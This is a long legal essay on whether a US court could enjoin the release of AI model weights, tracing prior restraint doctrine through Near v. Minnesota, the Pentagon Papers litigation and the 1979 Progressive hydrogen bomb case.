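# Prior restraint and AI model weights: could a US court halt a release, and how quickly?

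## What a prior restraint is and what a weight release is

A prior restraint is a government or court order that forbids expression before it occurs. US courts presume that such an order violates the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press, and the government must persuade them otherwise. Punishing a speaker afterwards is often easier to justify. The law on prior restraint developed through disputes over newspapers, pamphlets, paperbacks and films. Courts have since had to apply it to computer files, and it is an awkward fit for the files that hold a trained AI model.

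Suppose that on a Monday an American developer says it will post the weights of its latest model on a public website on Thursday. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them, the model's architecture (how the numbers fit together) and enough computing power can run the model. Government officials think this one would help amateurs make a biological weapon. With three days left, they ask a federal judge to order the company not to publish. If the judge refuses and the officials are right, no later ruling can undo the release. But an order would take away the company's right to publish, at least temporarily, before anyone has proved anything against it.

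### Why a ban beforehand counts as worse than a penalty afterwards

Suspicion of prior restraint goes back to English press licensing. Under the *Licensing of the Press Act 1662*, no private person could print a book or pamphlet until an official had approved it. Law books went to the Lord Chancellor or the senior judges, history and affairs of state to the Secretaries of State, heraldry to the Earl Marshal, and most other subjects to the Archbishop of Canterbury or the Bishop of London. The licenser had to certify in writing that the text contained nothing against the Christian faith, the government or good manners. The system ran from 1662 to 1679 and again from 1685 to 1695, when the House of Commons let it lapse. Justia's *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint*, a summary of the American case law, describes a "great struggle" for the right to publish without a licence. But Deazley's *Commentary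 on the Licensing Act 1662* (2008) finds that members of the Commons complained mainly about restraint of trade and the booksellers' monopoly, though they also observed that the common law could punish seditious writers even without licensing.

In 1769 the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that liberty of the press "consists in laying no previous restraints upon publications". In his view, anyone may publish what he pleases, but a person who publishes something illegal "must take the consequence of his own temerity". He argued that a licenser subjected "all freedom of sentiment to the prejudices of one man", whereas a trial after publication left the will free and punished only its abuse.

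This was a narrow freedom. Blackstone thought the truth of the words was irrelevant in a criminal libel case, as the fuller passage in *Blackstone's Commentaries (1765-69) on Seditious Libel*, a post on a legal blog, shows. According to the same post, Americans of the early republic argued over whether he had English law right. Bird (2020), in *The Revolution in Freedoms of Press and Speech*, calls it the conventional view that he summarized the law faithfully. American courts now also limit punishment after publication, far more than Blackstone would have, but like him they object more strongly to prior restraint.

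An injunction is a court order to do something or to refrain from it. Its timing troubles courts when it restrains speech, even though an order from a judge may seem less harmful than one from a licenser. The injunction takes effect as soon as the judge issues it. If a newspaper is instead prosecuted for printing something illegal, readers already have the text, the prosecutor has to convince a jury, and the sentence can wait until the appeals are over. In *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a state order that kept reporters from publishing a murder suspect's confessions before trial, and it called prior restraint an "immediate and irreversible sanction". Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the threat of later punishment "chills" speech, while a prior restraint "freezes" it, at least for the time.

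Judges enforce injunctions through contempt, which means fines or jail for disobeying the court. An injunction also leaves a speaker worse off than a criminal statute does, because someone prosecuted under a statute can argue at trial that it is unconstitutional, while someone who defies an injunction usually cannot make that argument about the injunction. Harvard's *Critical Legal Readings of Walker v. Birmingham* explains that under this principle, called the collateral bar rule, a person who disobeys an order without first asking the judge to lift it loses the chance to attack it later. In *Walker* (1967), the Supreme Court upheld contempt penalties against civil rights protesters who had ignored a state court's order that they believed unconstitutional. The rule has narrow exceptions, such as for a transparently invalid order, but a careful lawyer would not advise a client to rely on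 one. A developer that posted weights despite an injunction could be punished for contempt even if an appeal would have shown the injunction to be wrong.

### *Near v. Minnesota*

These ideas entered American constitutional law through a 1925 Minnesota law against "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" periodicals. The Minnesota Historical Society's *Near v. Minnesota* traces the law to personal attacks in a Duluth paper called the *Rip-saw*. Two state legislators drafted the bill, which let a judge close a publication without a jury. Anyone in the business of publishing such a periodical was guilty of a nuisance, a legal category that also covers things like foul smells and blocked roads.

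The test case is *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), and the facts here come from the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion. In the autumn of 1927, Jay Near's *Saturday Press* published nine issues in Minneapolis. Its articles charged that a Jewish gangster ran the city's gambling, bootlegging and racketeering while officials ignored it. They accused the police chief of taking part in graft, the mayor of neglecting his duties, and the county attorney, Floyd Olson, of failing to act. Much of the paper was crude antisemitism. After the first issue, gunmen shot one of the men who ran the paper.

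Olson sued to close the paper. On November 22, 1927, at the start of the case, a judge relying only on the complaint barred the defendants from publishing any future issue of the *Saturday Press*, or similar matter under any other name, until the court could consider a temporary injunction. At the trial, Olson's side submitted the complaint and the nine issues, and Near offered no evidence. The judge made the ban permanent. Anyone who broke it risked a fine of up to $1,000 or up to twelve months in the county jail.

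On June 1, 1931, three and a half years after that first order, the Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes judged the law by how it worked rather than by its use of the word "nuisance". The state could bring a publisher before a judge, and the publisher then had to prove both that the charges were true and that he had printed them with good motives. If he failed, his paper closed, and he could go to jail for publishing another issue. Hughes wrote that this was "of the essence of censorship". He reasoned that if a legislature could make publishers justify themselves to a judge in advance, it could also make them do so to an administrator, and from there it was "but a step to a complete system of censorship". Officials who thought they had been defamed could sue for libel. Hughes added that the decision did not depend on whether Near's accusations were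 true.

Justice Pierce Butler, writing for the four dissenters, thought the majority had misread Blackstone. He argued that the old restraints had subjected every text to an official's approval before publication, whereas Minnesota had acted through a court, only after nine issues were out, and against a business the court had found to be a nuisance. This is a fair point about the history, but the majority looked at the injunction's practical effect. An editor who wanted to criticize the police chief again would have to satisfy a judge about the new article or risk contempt, much as an author once had to satisfy a licenser. Butler also argued that libel suits do nothing against a publisher who has no money. That objection is stronger for model weights, since even a developer who can pay any fine cannot undo the publication.

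Hughes wrote that the rule against prior restraints had only a few exceptions, and he gave examples. In wartime, he wrote, no one would question that a government could stop a newspaper from printing the "sailing dates of transports" or the number and location of troops. It could also act against obscenity and against incitement to violence or to the overthrow of the government by force. None of these examples decided anything about the *Saturday Press*, so strictly they were commentary and did not bind later courts. Still, when the Justices disagreed in 1971 over how grave and how certain a danger must be, one of them used the example of a transport at sea.

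Hughes gave examples but no test, and the troopship is an unusually simple one. A sailing date is a single fact that an enemy can act on directly, and the need for secrecy ends when the ship docks. Weights are more complicated because somebody has to run the model, ask it the right questions and then carry out what it suggests. The danger, if there is one, also has no end date, so an order that begins as a short delay has no obvious stopping point.

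### The heavy presumption, and three ways to keep something unpublished

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that any system of prior restraint comes to it "bearing a heavy presumption against its constitutional validity", and "heavy presumption" became the usual name for the government's burden. The case was about paperbacks. A Rhode Island commission, set up to protect the morals of the young, wrote to book distributors about titles it thought objectionable for readers under eighteen. One wholesaler received at least 35 of these notices, which asked for his cooperation, mentioned that the commission could recommend prosecution, and told him that the local police had the list. He stopped filling orders and sent his men to collect unsold copies from the shops, and a police officer usually visited to check. The state had not formally banned any books, but the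 Court found that this was a system of prior restraint.

Butler's dissent in *Near* had relied on the ordinary rule that judges assume a state has good reason for its laws until someone clearly shows otherwise. The heavy presumption reverses that rule, so judges assume the restraint is unconstitutional and the government has to show otherwise. In 1971 the Court extended the phrase from commissions to judges' orders, using it to strike down an injunction against handing out leaflets in a Chicago suburb.

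A government can keep something from the public by injunction, licensing or criminal law, and the differences matter for AI models. An injunction applies to a particular party and usually a particular text, and a judge decides whether to grant it after hearing at least one side. Licensing requires everyone in a trade to get permission before publishing, so an official can prevent publication by doing nothing. The U.S. Supreme Court has tolerated some film licensing, but only with safeguards such as a burden of proof on the censor. Under a criminal statute, a speaker can publish and risk conviction by a jury. A harsh statute can deter speech as effectively as an injunction, and courts may strike it down on other First Amendment grounds, but they do not ordinarily call it a prior restraint because the state must win a trial before it can impose the penalty. *Bantam Books* was decided on this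 point, because Rhode Island had achieved suppression by pressuring distributors, without the safeguards of a criminal trial.

With three days to go, the officials in the example would ask for an injunction in stages. A temporary restraining order (TRO) is a short emergency order that preserves the situation until the judge can hold a hearing. Sometimes a judge grants one ex parte, after hearing only the side that asks. A preliminary injunction follows a hearing and lasts until the court decides the case, which can take months or years. Middle Tennessee State University's *Issuing injunctions in First Amendment cases* lists what a party must show to get one: that it will probably win and would probably suffer irreparable harm without the order (harm that no later judgment or payment could undo), that the balance of hardship favours it, and that the order serves the public interest.

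Both sides in a dispute over releasing weights could claim irreparable harm. The government would argue that nobody can retrieve the copies once the weights are out. The developer would answer that courts treat even a brief loss of First Amendment freedoms as irreparable in itself.

The government's burden is also no lighter when it asks for only a few days. *Prior Restraints on Speech* (Kennedy, 2022) quotes a 1993 case in which the Supreme Court defined prior restraint and called TROs "classic examples" of it. In *Nebraska Press*, the Court read its earlier decisions as suggesting that the burden is no lighter when a restraint is temporary. It accepted that some news can wait without serious injury and that editors often hold a story back to check it, but it regarded a delay imposed by the government as a different matter. There is a good argument that the doctrine is strictest for TROs.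 The "special vice" of a prior restraint, in a phrase Justia quotes from a 1973 case, is that it suppresses speech before a court has properly determined whether the Constitution protects it, and a judge who grants a TRO has had no time to determine that.

### What a weight release puts into the world

A large AI model consists mostly of weights, which are stored in a file that would show a reader only numbers. Training starts with weights that are close to random and adjusts them a little at a time, using an enormous quantity of text and other data, until the model predicts well. To run the finished model, a program turns a question into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of arithmetic, and turns the result back into words.

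The file is large but manageable. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive and downloads in about twenty minutes over a one-gigabit connection. A model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes and downloads in about four and a half hours. Copying a model of that size doesn't require the expensive hardware needed to run it.

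Most people who use the leading models never have access to the weights. They send questions to the developer's servers and get answers back. The developer can refuse some requests, watch for misuse, close accounts, and correct or withdraw the model. A court order works well in this arrangement because the company that receives it can shut off the model.

In a weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and gives up that control. Whoever has the file can share it or run the model on a private machine, where the developer can't see what they do. They can also train the model further, and a modest amount of extra training can remove its learned tendency to refuse dangerous requests. If the developer later finds a flaw or changes its mind, it can post a better version, but the old one will still work on every computer that has it.

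An injunction binds the defendant and its agents, but not strangers who downloaded a file before the order came, many of whom would live in other countries. In *Nebraska Press* the Court asked how well the order would actually prevent the harm, and counted its limits against the government. The murders in that case had happened in a community of 850 people, where talk would spread the story whatever the newspapers did. Before Thursday, the officials in the example can make a good case that an order would work, because the developer holds the only copies. An order that reached the company on Friday could make it take down its own page, but would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

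## The Pentagon Papers, 1971

Forty years after *Near*, the federal government asked a judge, for the first time, to stop a newspaper from printing information on national security grounds. The information was a top secret history of the Vietnam War up to early 1968. Robert McNamara had commissioned it as Secretary of Defense, and a Pentagon team wrote it between 1967 and 1969. It filled 47 volumes and about 7,000 pages.

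*The Pentagon Papers in the Federal Courts* (Kobrick, 2019) describes how the study leaked. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst who had worked on the study and then turned against the war, began photocopying it in 1969. He gave excerpts to several antiwar members of Congress, but none would release them. In March 1971 he delivered copies to Neil Sheehan, a reporter at the *New York Times*, and the newspaper spent about three months reviewing them in secret.

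### How the *Times* was stopped

The *Times* published the first article on Sunday, June 13, 1971, drawing on documents suggesting that President Lyndon Johnson's administration had misled the public about its plans for the war. President Richard Nixon first thought about punishing the leaker and about how bad the story made his Democratic predecessors look. On Monday his adviser John Ehrlichman warned him that the Attorney General might lose the right to prosecute the *Times* unless he put the paper on notice. Nixon agreed to act, and in a recorded call that day he said of the *Times*, "they're our enemies". The government sent a telegram of protest, but the paper kept publishing.

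Kobrick dates the lawsuit to that Monday. But Oakes, one of the judges who heard the appeal, recalls in *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint Since the Pentagon Papers* (1982) that the government went to court on Tuesday, June 15, after the third installment had gone to press.

The case went to Murray Gurfein, a former wartime intelligence officer whom Nixon had appointed to the federal bench a month earlier. On Tuesday he granted a TRO without giving an opinion on which side was right. Gurfein (1971), in *United States v. New York Times Company*, reasoned that any temporary harm from not publishing was "far outweighed by the irreparable harm" the government might suffer if it turned out to have a good case. Judges often decide emergency requests by comparing harms this way, but the method fits badly with the heavy presumption against prior restraint. If the government only has to allege a grave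 danger, a few days' delay in publishing will nearly always look like the smaller harm.

Gurfein held a hearing on Friday, June 18, and closed part of it to the public while officials explained the danger. Only the lawyers, two representatives of the *Times* and the government's witnesses, who came from the State Department, the Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, could attend the closed part. Gurfein had not been able to read all the volumes, so he asked the government to pinpoint the passages that worried it most.

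They did not persuade him, and on Saturday he refused a preliminary injunction. He found "no cogent reasons" why the documents would vitally affect national security, beyond the embarrassment that follows any leak. He accepted that a court could stop a newspaper from printing material "absolutely vital to current national security", but he thought these documents were history, and none of it recent. Without access to the White House recordings, he also found that the government had sued in "absolute good faith".

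The *Times* had won but still could not publish. Gurfein kept his order in force for part of Saturday so that the government could appeal, and the appeals court extended the ban.

### The *Post* and the split between the appeals courts

The *Washington Post* had obtained its own copy and published its first article on Friday, June 18. According to Famous Trials, a website of trial histories, Assistant Attorney General William Rehnquist called the paper's editor, Ben Bradlee, and asked for the documents. Bradlee declined, and the government sued the same day.

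Judge Gerhard Gesell refused to grant even a temporary restraining order against the *Post*. He had "no precise information" about how publication would injure the country, and he expected whoever held the papers to keep leaking them. He regretted that the *Post* would not voluntarily delay its articles for two or three days. If the *Post* was breaking the law, he wrote, the government's only remedy was to prosecute it.

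Within hours, at 1:20 on Saturday morning, a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reversed his ruling by two votes to one. The majority acknowledged that the government had not identified any particular harm, but did not see how a judge could dismiss the documents as mere history without a hearing or even a cursory look at them. Judge J. Skelly Wright dissented. He pointed out that the officials knew what was in the 47 volumes and could have named at least one specific harm from printing something in them. They had offered only the classification stamp and a general statement about national security.

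The appeals court had also given Gesell a deadline. His hearing on Monday, June 21, began at 8 a.m., and he ruled shortly before 5 p.m. He told the government to produce any document whose disclosure would do irreparable harm, reviewed those it chose, and again refused to stop the *Post* from publishing. The appeals court kept the ban in place while it considered the case.

On Tuesday both appeals courts sat en banc (with all their available judges), and on Wednesday afternoon they ruled differently. In New York, the Second Circuit voted five to three in *United States v. New York Times Company* (1971) to send the case back to Gurfein, who was to decide by July 3 whether particular items on a government list posed a "grave and immediate danger". The *Times* could print the rest from June 25. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit voted seven to two for the *Post* in *United States v. Washington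 Post Company* (1971). It agreed with Gesell that the government's proof fell short, but delayed the effect of its decision until 6 p.m. on Friday so the government could go to the Supreme Court.

The judges in Washington also doubted that any order could still work. By Thursday the *Los Angeles Times* and eight papers in the Knight chain had published stories from the study. The government also pursued some of the other newspapers, obtaining orders against the *Boston Globe* on June 22 and the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* on June 26 (Rudenstine, *The Pentagon Papers Case*, 1991). A federal judge wondered whether the Justice Department was swatting at "a swarm of bees", according to *Ellsberg*, a Time report from those weeks.

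### Fifteen days of silence

The Supreme Court took both cases on Friday, June 25, and set argument for 11 o'clock the next morning. Its short order in *U.S. v. Washington Post Co* (1971) kept the ban on the *Post* in the meantime, but only for items on the government's list and any others the government specified by 5 p.m. that Friday. Justices Hugo Black, William Douglas, William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall would have allowed no restraint. The other five kept one in force while they considered the case, including Potter Stewart and Byron White, who voted for the newspapers five days later.

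*New York Times Company v. United States* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court's record of the oral argument, shows that the Court refused on Saturday to hear part of the argument in private. It did accept a sealed brief in which Solicitor General Erwin Griswold, the government's advocate, listed the passages he thought most dangerous. Four volumes described secret peace contacts through other countries. Some passages might offend allies with troops in Vietnam and slow the American withdrawal, and others named CIA agents still active in Southeast Asia. Griswold also feared harm to talks about prisoners of war, and warned that the longer prisoners were held, "the more will die".

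On Wednesday, June 30, the U.S. Supreme Court (1971) ruled for the newspapers by six votes to three, and they resumed publishing the study at once. The *Times* had printed nothing from it for fifteen days and the *Post* for about eleven. Kobrick points out that none of the five courts found a preliminary injunction justified. Judges had stopped publication through a series of temporary orders, issued to give themselves, or the court above them, time to think.

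That loss was serious but limited for a newspaper, because the history was still worth reading in July. Even a short ban was useful to the government only while it held, and other papers were already undermining it.

### What the Court agreed on

The Court's decision is a per curiam (unsigned) opinion of a few paragraphs. The Court repeated the heavy presumption from *Bantam Books* and added, from the 1971 leafleting case, that the government "carries a heavy burden of showing justification". It noted that Gurfein, Gesell and the D.C. Circuit had all found that the government had not met that burden, and wrote "We agree" without adding any analysis of its own.

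The six Justices in the majority agreed that the government had lost, but they did not settle what it would have had to prove to win. Each of the nine Justices wrote a separate opinion.

Black and Douglas came closest to an absolute rule. Black thought the Court should have thrown out the bans without hearing argument. He called every moment they lasted a "flagrant, indefensible, and continuing violation of the First Amendment", and regretted that some colleagues would sometimes let courts block the publication of news. He wrote that "security" was too vague a word to override the Constitution. Douglas agreed that the First Amendment left no room for government restraint of the press. He had read the government's sealed list and found it was "all history, not future events". He did not address what Congress might do under its power to declare war, since it had not declared one.

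Brennan allowed one very narrow exception. The government had argued throughout that publication "could", "might" or "may" do harm, and he replied that the First Amendment does not permit a prior restraint based on surmise. The government had to allege and prove that publication would "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause an event comparable to endangering a troopship already at sea. The comparison came from the wartime examples in *Near*. He was willing to assume that in peacetime the exception might also cover information that would "set in motion a nuclear holocaust", but the government had not alleged anything like that.

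Brennan applied the same test to temporary orders. He accepted that the novelty of the case might excuse some of the lower courts' actions, but he warned judges not to treat those actions as precedent. In his view, a judge may not ban publication even to gain time to examine a claim of danger, because the government must make its case before any order issues. No other Justice joined his opinion, and the per curiam opinion mentions temporary orders only to lift the Court's own.

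Stewart wrote that the executive has enormous power over defense and foreign affairs, with few checks from Congress or the courts, and that an informed public might be the only effective restraint on it. Because the executive held this power, he reasoned, it was also responsible for keeping its own secrets. He suggested it would do that better if it classified less, since "when everything is classified, then nothing is classified". He was convinced that the government was right to want some of the documents kept secret. But he could not say that disclosing any of them would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or the public, so he voted against blocking publication.

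White and Stewart joined each other's opinions. White had examined the most sensitive material and was confident that publishing it would do "substantial damage to public interests", but he voted for the newspapers. The two Justices in the middle both believed that the government had a real secret to protect, and neither thought that was enough to stop publication, which is perhaps the best measure of how heavy the government's burden was in 1971.

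### An injunction without a statute

Marshall asked whether the courts had the power to issue this injunction when Congress had never authorized it. His objection rested on the separation of powers, the principle that Congress makes the laws, the President carries them out and the courts interpret them. He did not say how much danger would justify an injunction.

The government relied partly on the Espionage Act, a 1917 law against spying. Section 793(e) makes it a crime for someone with unauthorized possession of defense information to willfully communicate it to a person not entitled to receive it. But the section omits the word "publish", which appears in neighboring sections on troop movements, military photographs and codes. Gurfein and Douglas inferred that Congress had deliberately excluded newspapers. Even if the section does cover newspapers, it provides for fines and prison and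 does not mention injunctions.

Congress had also refused to grant the kind of power the administration was now asking judges for. In 1917 it rejected a proposal to let the President, in wartime or under threat of war, prohibit the publication of defense information that might help an enemy. In 1957 it rejected a government commission's proposal to make it a crime for anyone to disclose information classified secret or top secret.

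Marshall argued that the courts should not grant an injunction whether or not publication was already a crime. If it was, the government could prosecute, and it had not tried to show that prosecution would be inadequate. If it was not, Congress had chosen not to forbid publication, and a court that forbade it would be making law. He wrote that persuading one judge might be more convenient than persuading Congress or a jury, but that the Constitution "did not provide for government by injunction".

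Griswold answered that the President needed no statute, because he had authority over foreign affairs and was commander-in-chief. Gurfein had partly accepted an argument of this kind. He thought it clear from older cases that the United States could sue to protect its vital interests even without a statute providing for it, but he went on to find that this suit failed.

White relied partly on the lack of a statute authorizing the injunction. He found that the government had not met its burden, "at least in the absence of express and appropriately limited congressional authorization". Congress had authorized orders restricting speech in other fields, he noted, including labor disputes, unfair competition and copyright, but those orders protect different interests, and the government was asking to suppress information about its own affairs. Stewart added that if Congress passed a law allowing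 civil suits of this kind, the courts would have to decide whether it was constitutional.

None of the six said that a statute would be enough by itself, and Black and Douglas would almost certainly have struck one down. But a statute would have given the government an answer to Marshall and perhaps a better chance with White. The 1979 hydrogen bomb case raised that possibility, because Congress had legislated specifically on nuclear weapons information.

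### The complaint about haste

Chief Justice Warren Burger and Justices John Marshall Harlan and Harry Blackmun dissented, and all three thought the courts had moved far too fast. Harlan called the Court's handling of the cases "almost irresponsibly feverish" and set out the timetable. The *Times* filed its petition at about 11 a.m. on Thursday, June 24. The record of its case reached the Court at 7 or 8 on Friday evening, and the briefs arrived less than two hours before Saturday's argument.

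Burger complained that no judge at any level knew all the facts, and that lawyers on both sides could not answer factual questions because they had not had time to read the documents. He blamed the *Times*, which had held the papers for three or four months while it prepared its articles, and he saw no reason why the public's right to know suddenly had to be enforced within days. He would have let Gurfein finish the hearing that the Second Circuit had ordered and kept the ban on the disputed items in the meantime.

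This has some merit. Judge Malcolm Wilkey, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, noted that the government did not know which documents the *Post* held until the paper supplied a partial list the night before Gesell's second hearing. But the government was already familiar with the study. A senior Defense Department official testified that he had been reviewing it since November 1969 to decide whether a Senate committee could have it, and was still doing so the week before the first article. Oakes also disputes Blackmun's statement that the New York judges had not examined the basic material. He says the appeals judges had time to look at the documents and testimony the government considered most important. He admits he had doubts about one cable and some material on Thailand.

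The ban itself created the hurry, because every extra day the judges spent studying the case was another day of censorship. If they had lifted the ban while they deliberated, publication would have left them nothing to decide. Harlan accepted the longer censorship and would have continued the restraints for as long as the courts needed to act responsibly.

He also thought judges should have a much narrower role. They could ask whether the subject fell within the President's power over foreign relations, and they could insist that the Secretary of State or the Secretary of Defense had personally concluded that disclosure would irreparably impair national security. After that, they should not reconsider how likely or serious the harm was. Burger and Blackmun joined this opinion. If it had won two more votes, an official's sworn statement would have come close to deciding such a case.

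Blackmun wanted the lower courts to develop proper standards for weighing the press's broad right to print against the government's "very narrow right" to prevent it. Wilkey had predicted that some documents could lead to the deaths of soldiers and the destruction of alliances, and Blackmun feared that Wilkey might be right. If so, he warned, the nation would know "where the responsibility for these sad consequences rests".

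Griswold later dismissed the danger he had argued for. In a passage that the National Security Archive reproduces, he wrote that he had never seen it "even suggested that there was such an actual threat". He thought that publishing facts about past events very rarely endangers current security, apart from details of weapons systems. He had the benefit of hindsight, and the judges may not have been able to know this in June 1971. Still, his reversal suggests that sincere and urgent predictions from senior officials can be wrong, which is a reason to be wary of Harlan's approach.

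### Which test survived

Lawyers and judges have quoted several phrases from the litigation as if each were the rule, but the standards in those phrases differ a good deal.

| Who used the wording | What publication would have to do | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| The government, as White described its position | Threaten "grave and irreparable" injury to the public interest | The Court ruled against the government |
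| Second Circuit | Pose a "grave and immediate danger to the security of the United States" | The Supreme Court reversed the order |
| Brennan | "inevitably, directly, and immediately cause" an event "kindred to imperiling the safety of a transport already at sea" | No other Justice joined |
| Stewart | "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people" | White joined |

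"Grave and irreparable" therefore began as the losing side's standard. White's opinion in *New York Times v. United States* attributes it to the government in a footnote and says that much of the difficulty with the government's case lay in it. The standard doesn't require harm to be certain or immediate, the two points on which the government was weakest. The government's brief conceded that the harm might not come at once and argued that a "real likelihood" of disaster was enough. "Grave and immediate" does cover timing, but it still requires only a danger, not certain harm. A later opinion in *SEC v. Lowe*, a securities case, quoted the phrase "grave and immediate" from the Second Circuit's reversed order as an example of when a prior restraint might be allowed.

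No test had five votes. Black and Douglas accepted none, Marshall proposed none, and Brennan and Stewart each described the burden in their own words. But later judges have generally treated Stewart's sentence as the standard for national security cases. One reason is the Supreme Court's 1977 rule that when a majority agrees on the result but not the reasons, lower courts should follow the narrowest grounds among the Justices who agreed. Stewart's opinion is a plausible candidate because it rules out fewer injunctions than Brennan's or Black's. The vote count also supports using Stewart's test, since a government that satisfied him and White in 1971 could have added their votes to the three dissenters' and won, provided White did not insist on a statute.

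Brennan helped to establish Stewart's wording. Oakes notes that Brennan's separate opinion in *Nebraska Press* in 1976, which Stewart and Marshall joined, used Stewart's sentence for military secrets instead of Brennan's own. Three years later, the judge in the hydrogen bomb case also measured the danger against Stewart's words. Courts have not always used the test, though. When the CIA censored a book by Victor Marchetti, a former officer who had signed a secrecy agreement, an appeals court asked only whether the deleted passages contained properly classified information, because of that agreement.

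Four words in Stewart's sentence matter in practice. "Surely" requires more than a serious risk. "Direct" concerns the chain of events between publication and injury, and "immediate" concerns how long that chain takes. "Irreparable" excludes damage the country could later repair. Stewart, unlike Brennan, did not require the harm to resemble the loss of a troopship, so his wording adapts more easily to dangers that nobody had in mind in 1971.

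Courts sometimes overlook how Stewart used this standard. He wrote that the newspapers had to win because he could not find such damage, which makes proof of the damage necessary for an injunction. He did not write that such proof would be sufficient.

### Prosecution after publication

White voted against the injunction but warned the newspapers that the government, which had "mistakenly" chosen to seek one, could still succeed in another way. He wrote that he would have "no difficulty" upholding convictions under the espionage laws on facts that would not justify a prior restraint.

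To get an injunction, the government had to overcome the heavy presumption against prior restraint and prove what publication would do. In a prosecution, it would instead have to prove the elements of a crime Congress had defined, which might not include grave injury. For example, the law against publishing secrets about codes applies to classified information of a specified kind. Section 793(e) covers material "relating to the national defense", a phrase the Supreme Court had read broadly in 1941. White did not say that either newspaper had committed a crime, and he left open whether Gurfein was right that "communicates" excludes newspaper publication. But he pointed out that the section also punishes someone who willfully keeps such documents and fails to hand them over.

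Stewart joined this opinion, and Burger and Blackmun broadly agreed with what it said about criminal penalties. Four Justices therefore appeared open to prosecuting a newspaper that they could not, or might not, have stopped from publishing. Douglas thought the Espionage Act did not apply to the press at all.

The government never tested White's view by prosecuting the *Times* or the *Post*. It prosecuted Ellsberg and Anthony Russo, who had helped with the photocopying, for theft and espionage. Their trial began in January 1973, but Judge Matthew Byrne dismissed all the charges that May because of government misconduct. A secret White House unit had broken into the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist to look for his records, and the FBI had illegally recorded Ellsberg's conversations.

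## The Progressive's hydrogen bomb article, 1979

Eight years after losing the Pentagon Papers case, the government again asked a court to stop a publication on national security grounds, this time a magazine article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government won, and a federal judge in Wisconsin kept the article out of print for more than six months. It could point to a statute on nuclear weapons information, the kind of authority from Congress that several Justices had found missing in 1971.

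*The Progressive* was a left-leaning monthly in Madison with a circulation of about 40,000. In 1978 its editors asked Howard Morland, a freelance writer and former Air Force captain who had taken only a few science courses in college, to look into government secrecy about nuclear weapons. *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981) recounts that he spent six months reading, interviewing Energy Department officials and visiting weapons plants and museums. The book is well informed but not neutral, since DeVolpi, Marsh and their two colleagues all worked at Argonne National Laboratory, a government research center, commented on a draft of the article, and later gave evidence against the injunction. Morland said he had used only unclassified sources. He and the editors wanted to show that the hydrogen bomb, the country's most famous secret, was not really secret.

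### From manuscript to injunction

The Energy Department learned of the article before hearing from the editors. A graduate student reviewing a draft passed it to George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT. Rathjens urged the magazine not to print it, and when the editors refused, he gave the draft to the department. The editors then decided to submit the final version to the department themselves.

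Trial judge Robert Warren described the following events in his findings of fact in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). On February 27, 1979, the Department of Energy received the article with a letter from the managing editor, Samuel Day, asking officials to check its technical accuracy. They concluded that a significant portion was secret. On March 1, the department's general counsel telephoned Day and the editor, Erwin Knoll, and asked them not to publish it. On March 2, another official met the magazine's staff and offered to help rewrite the secret portions so the rest could be published. On March 7, its lawyer replied that the magazine would publish the article unless the government promptly obtained a temporary restraining order.

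The government filed its complaint on March 8. The next day, the first judge disqualified himself and the case went to Warren in Milwaukee, who heard both sides and granted the TRO. He wanted to keep it as short as possible and set a hearing for March 16. Both sides then asked for more time to file evidence, so he moved the hearing to March 26, which extended the order from one week to seventeen days with the magazine's consent.

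Many newspapers were slow to object. The *New York Times*, which had fought its own ban in 1971, wrote on March 11 that a week or two of restraint on a monthly magazine seemed "a tolerable price". The day before, Secretary of Energy James Schlesinger had telephoned editors at four large papers to calm them and to discourage anyone else from printing the article. One editor asked whether he cared about the precedent or the article, and Schlesinger said, "Both. Either would be sufficient." By March 25 the *Times* had changed its mind and argued that the government had not proved its case.

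On March 26, the deadline for the magazine's May issue, Warren announced that he was ready to grant a preliminary injunction but offered the parties one more chance to avoid it. The Federation of American Scientists, whose members included half of America's Nobel laureates, had suggested settling out of court. Warren proposed a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge, all with security clearances. The panel would try to resolve the dispute over deletions and report back in ten days. He gave both sides until 2 p.m. to decide.

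Warren would issue the injunction if either side refused mediation or if mediation failed. The government therefore had little reason to compromise, and the magazine would have been bargaining over how much to cut. Its editors and lawyers unanimously refused mediation, according to *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979), a Reuters report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. Their lawyer told Warren that they did not consider their First Amendment rights negotiable. Warren said he was disappointed and granted the injunction. He also ordered the magazine to account for every copy of the article and to keep its notes, sketches and tapes of restricted information in a safe place.

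### Secret from birth

The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act's category of Restricted Data, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and on producing nuclear material or using it for energy, unless the government has declassified it. The definition doesn't depend on who produced the information. The government read it to mean that a private citizen who worked out a weapons principle from library books had created a secret and could not lawfully publish it. Lawyers called such information "born secret" or "born classified".

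A December 1980 U.S. House committee report traces this rule to the wartime bomb project, when everything about the bomb was secret, including the project's existence. Senator Brien McMahon's bill of December 1945 would have guaranteed the free circulation of basic science and restricted only related technical information, within the limits of the Espionage Act. After news broke of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada, McMahon's committee decided that the Espionage Act was too weak. It renamed the section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information", gave up trying to separate science from technology, and created Restricted Data. Congress kept the category essentially unchanged when it rewrote the Atomic Energy Act in 1954.

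James Goodale, who had been the *New York Times*'s chief lawyer during the Pentagon Papers case, criticized this theory in the New York Law Journal three days before the injunction. He argued that if nobody had leaked or stolen the information, the government was censoring what was already public. Officials denied that the information was public.

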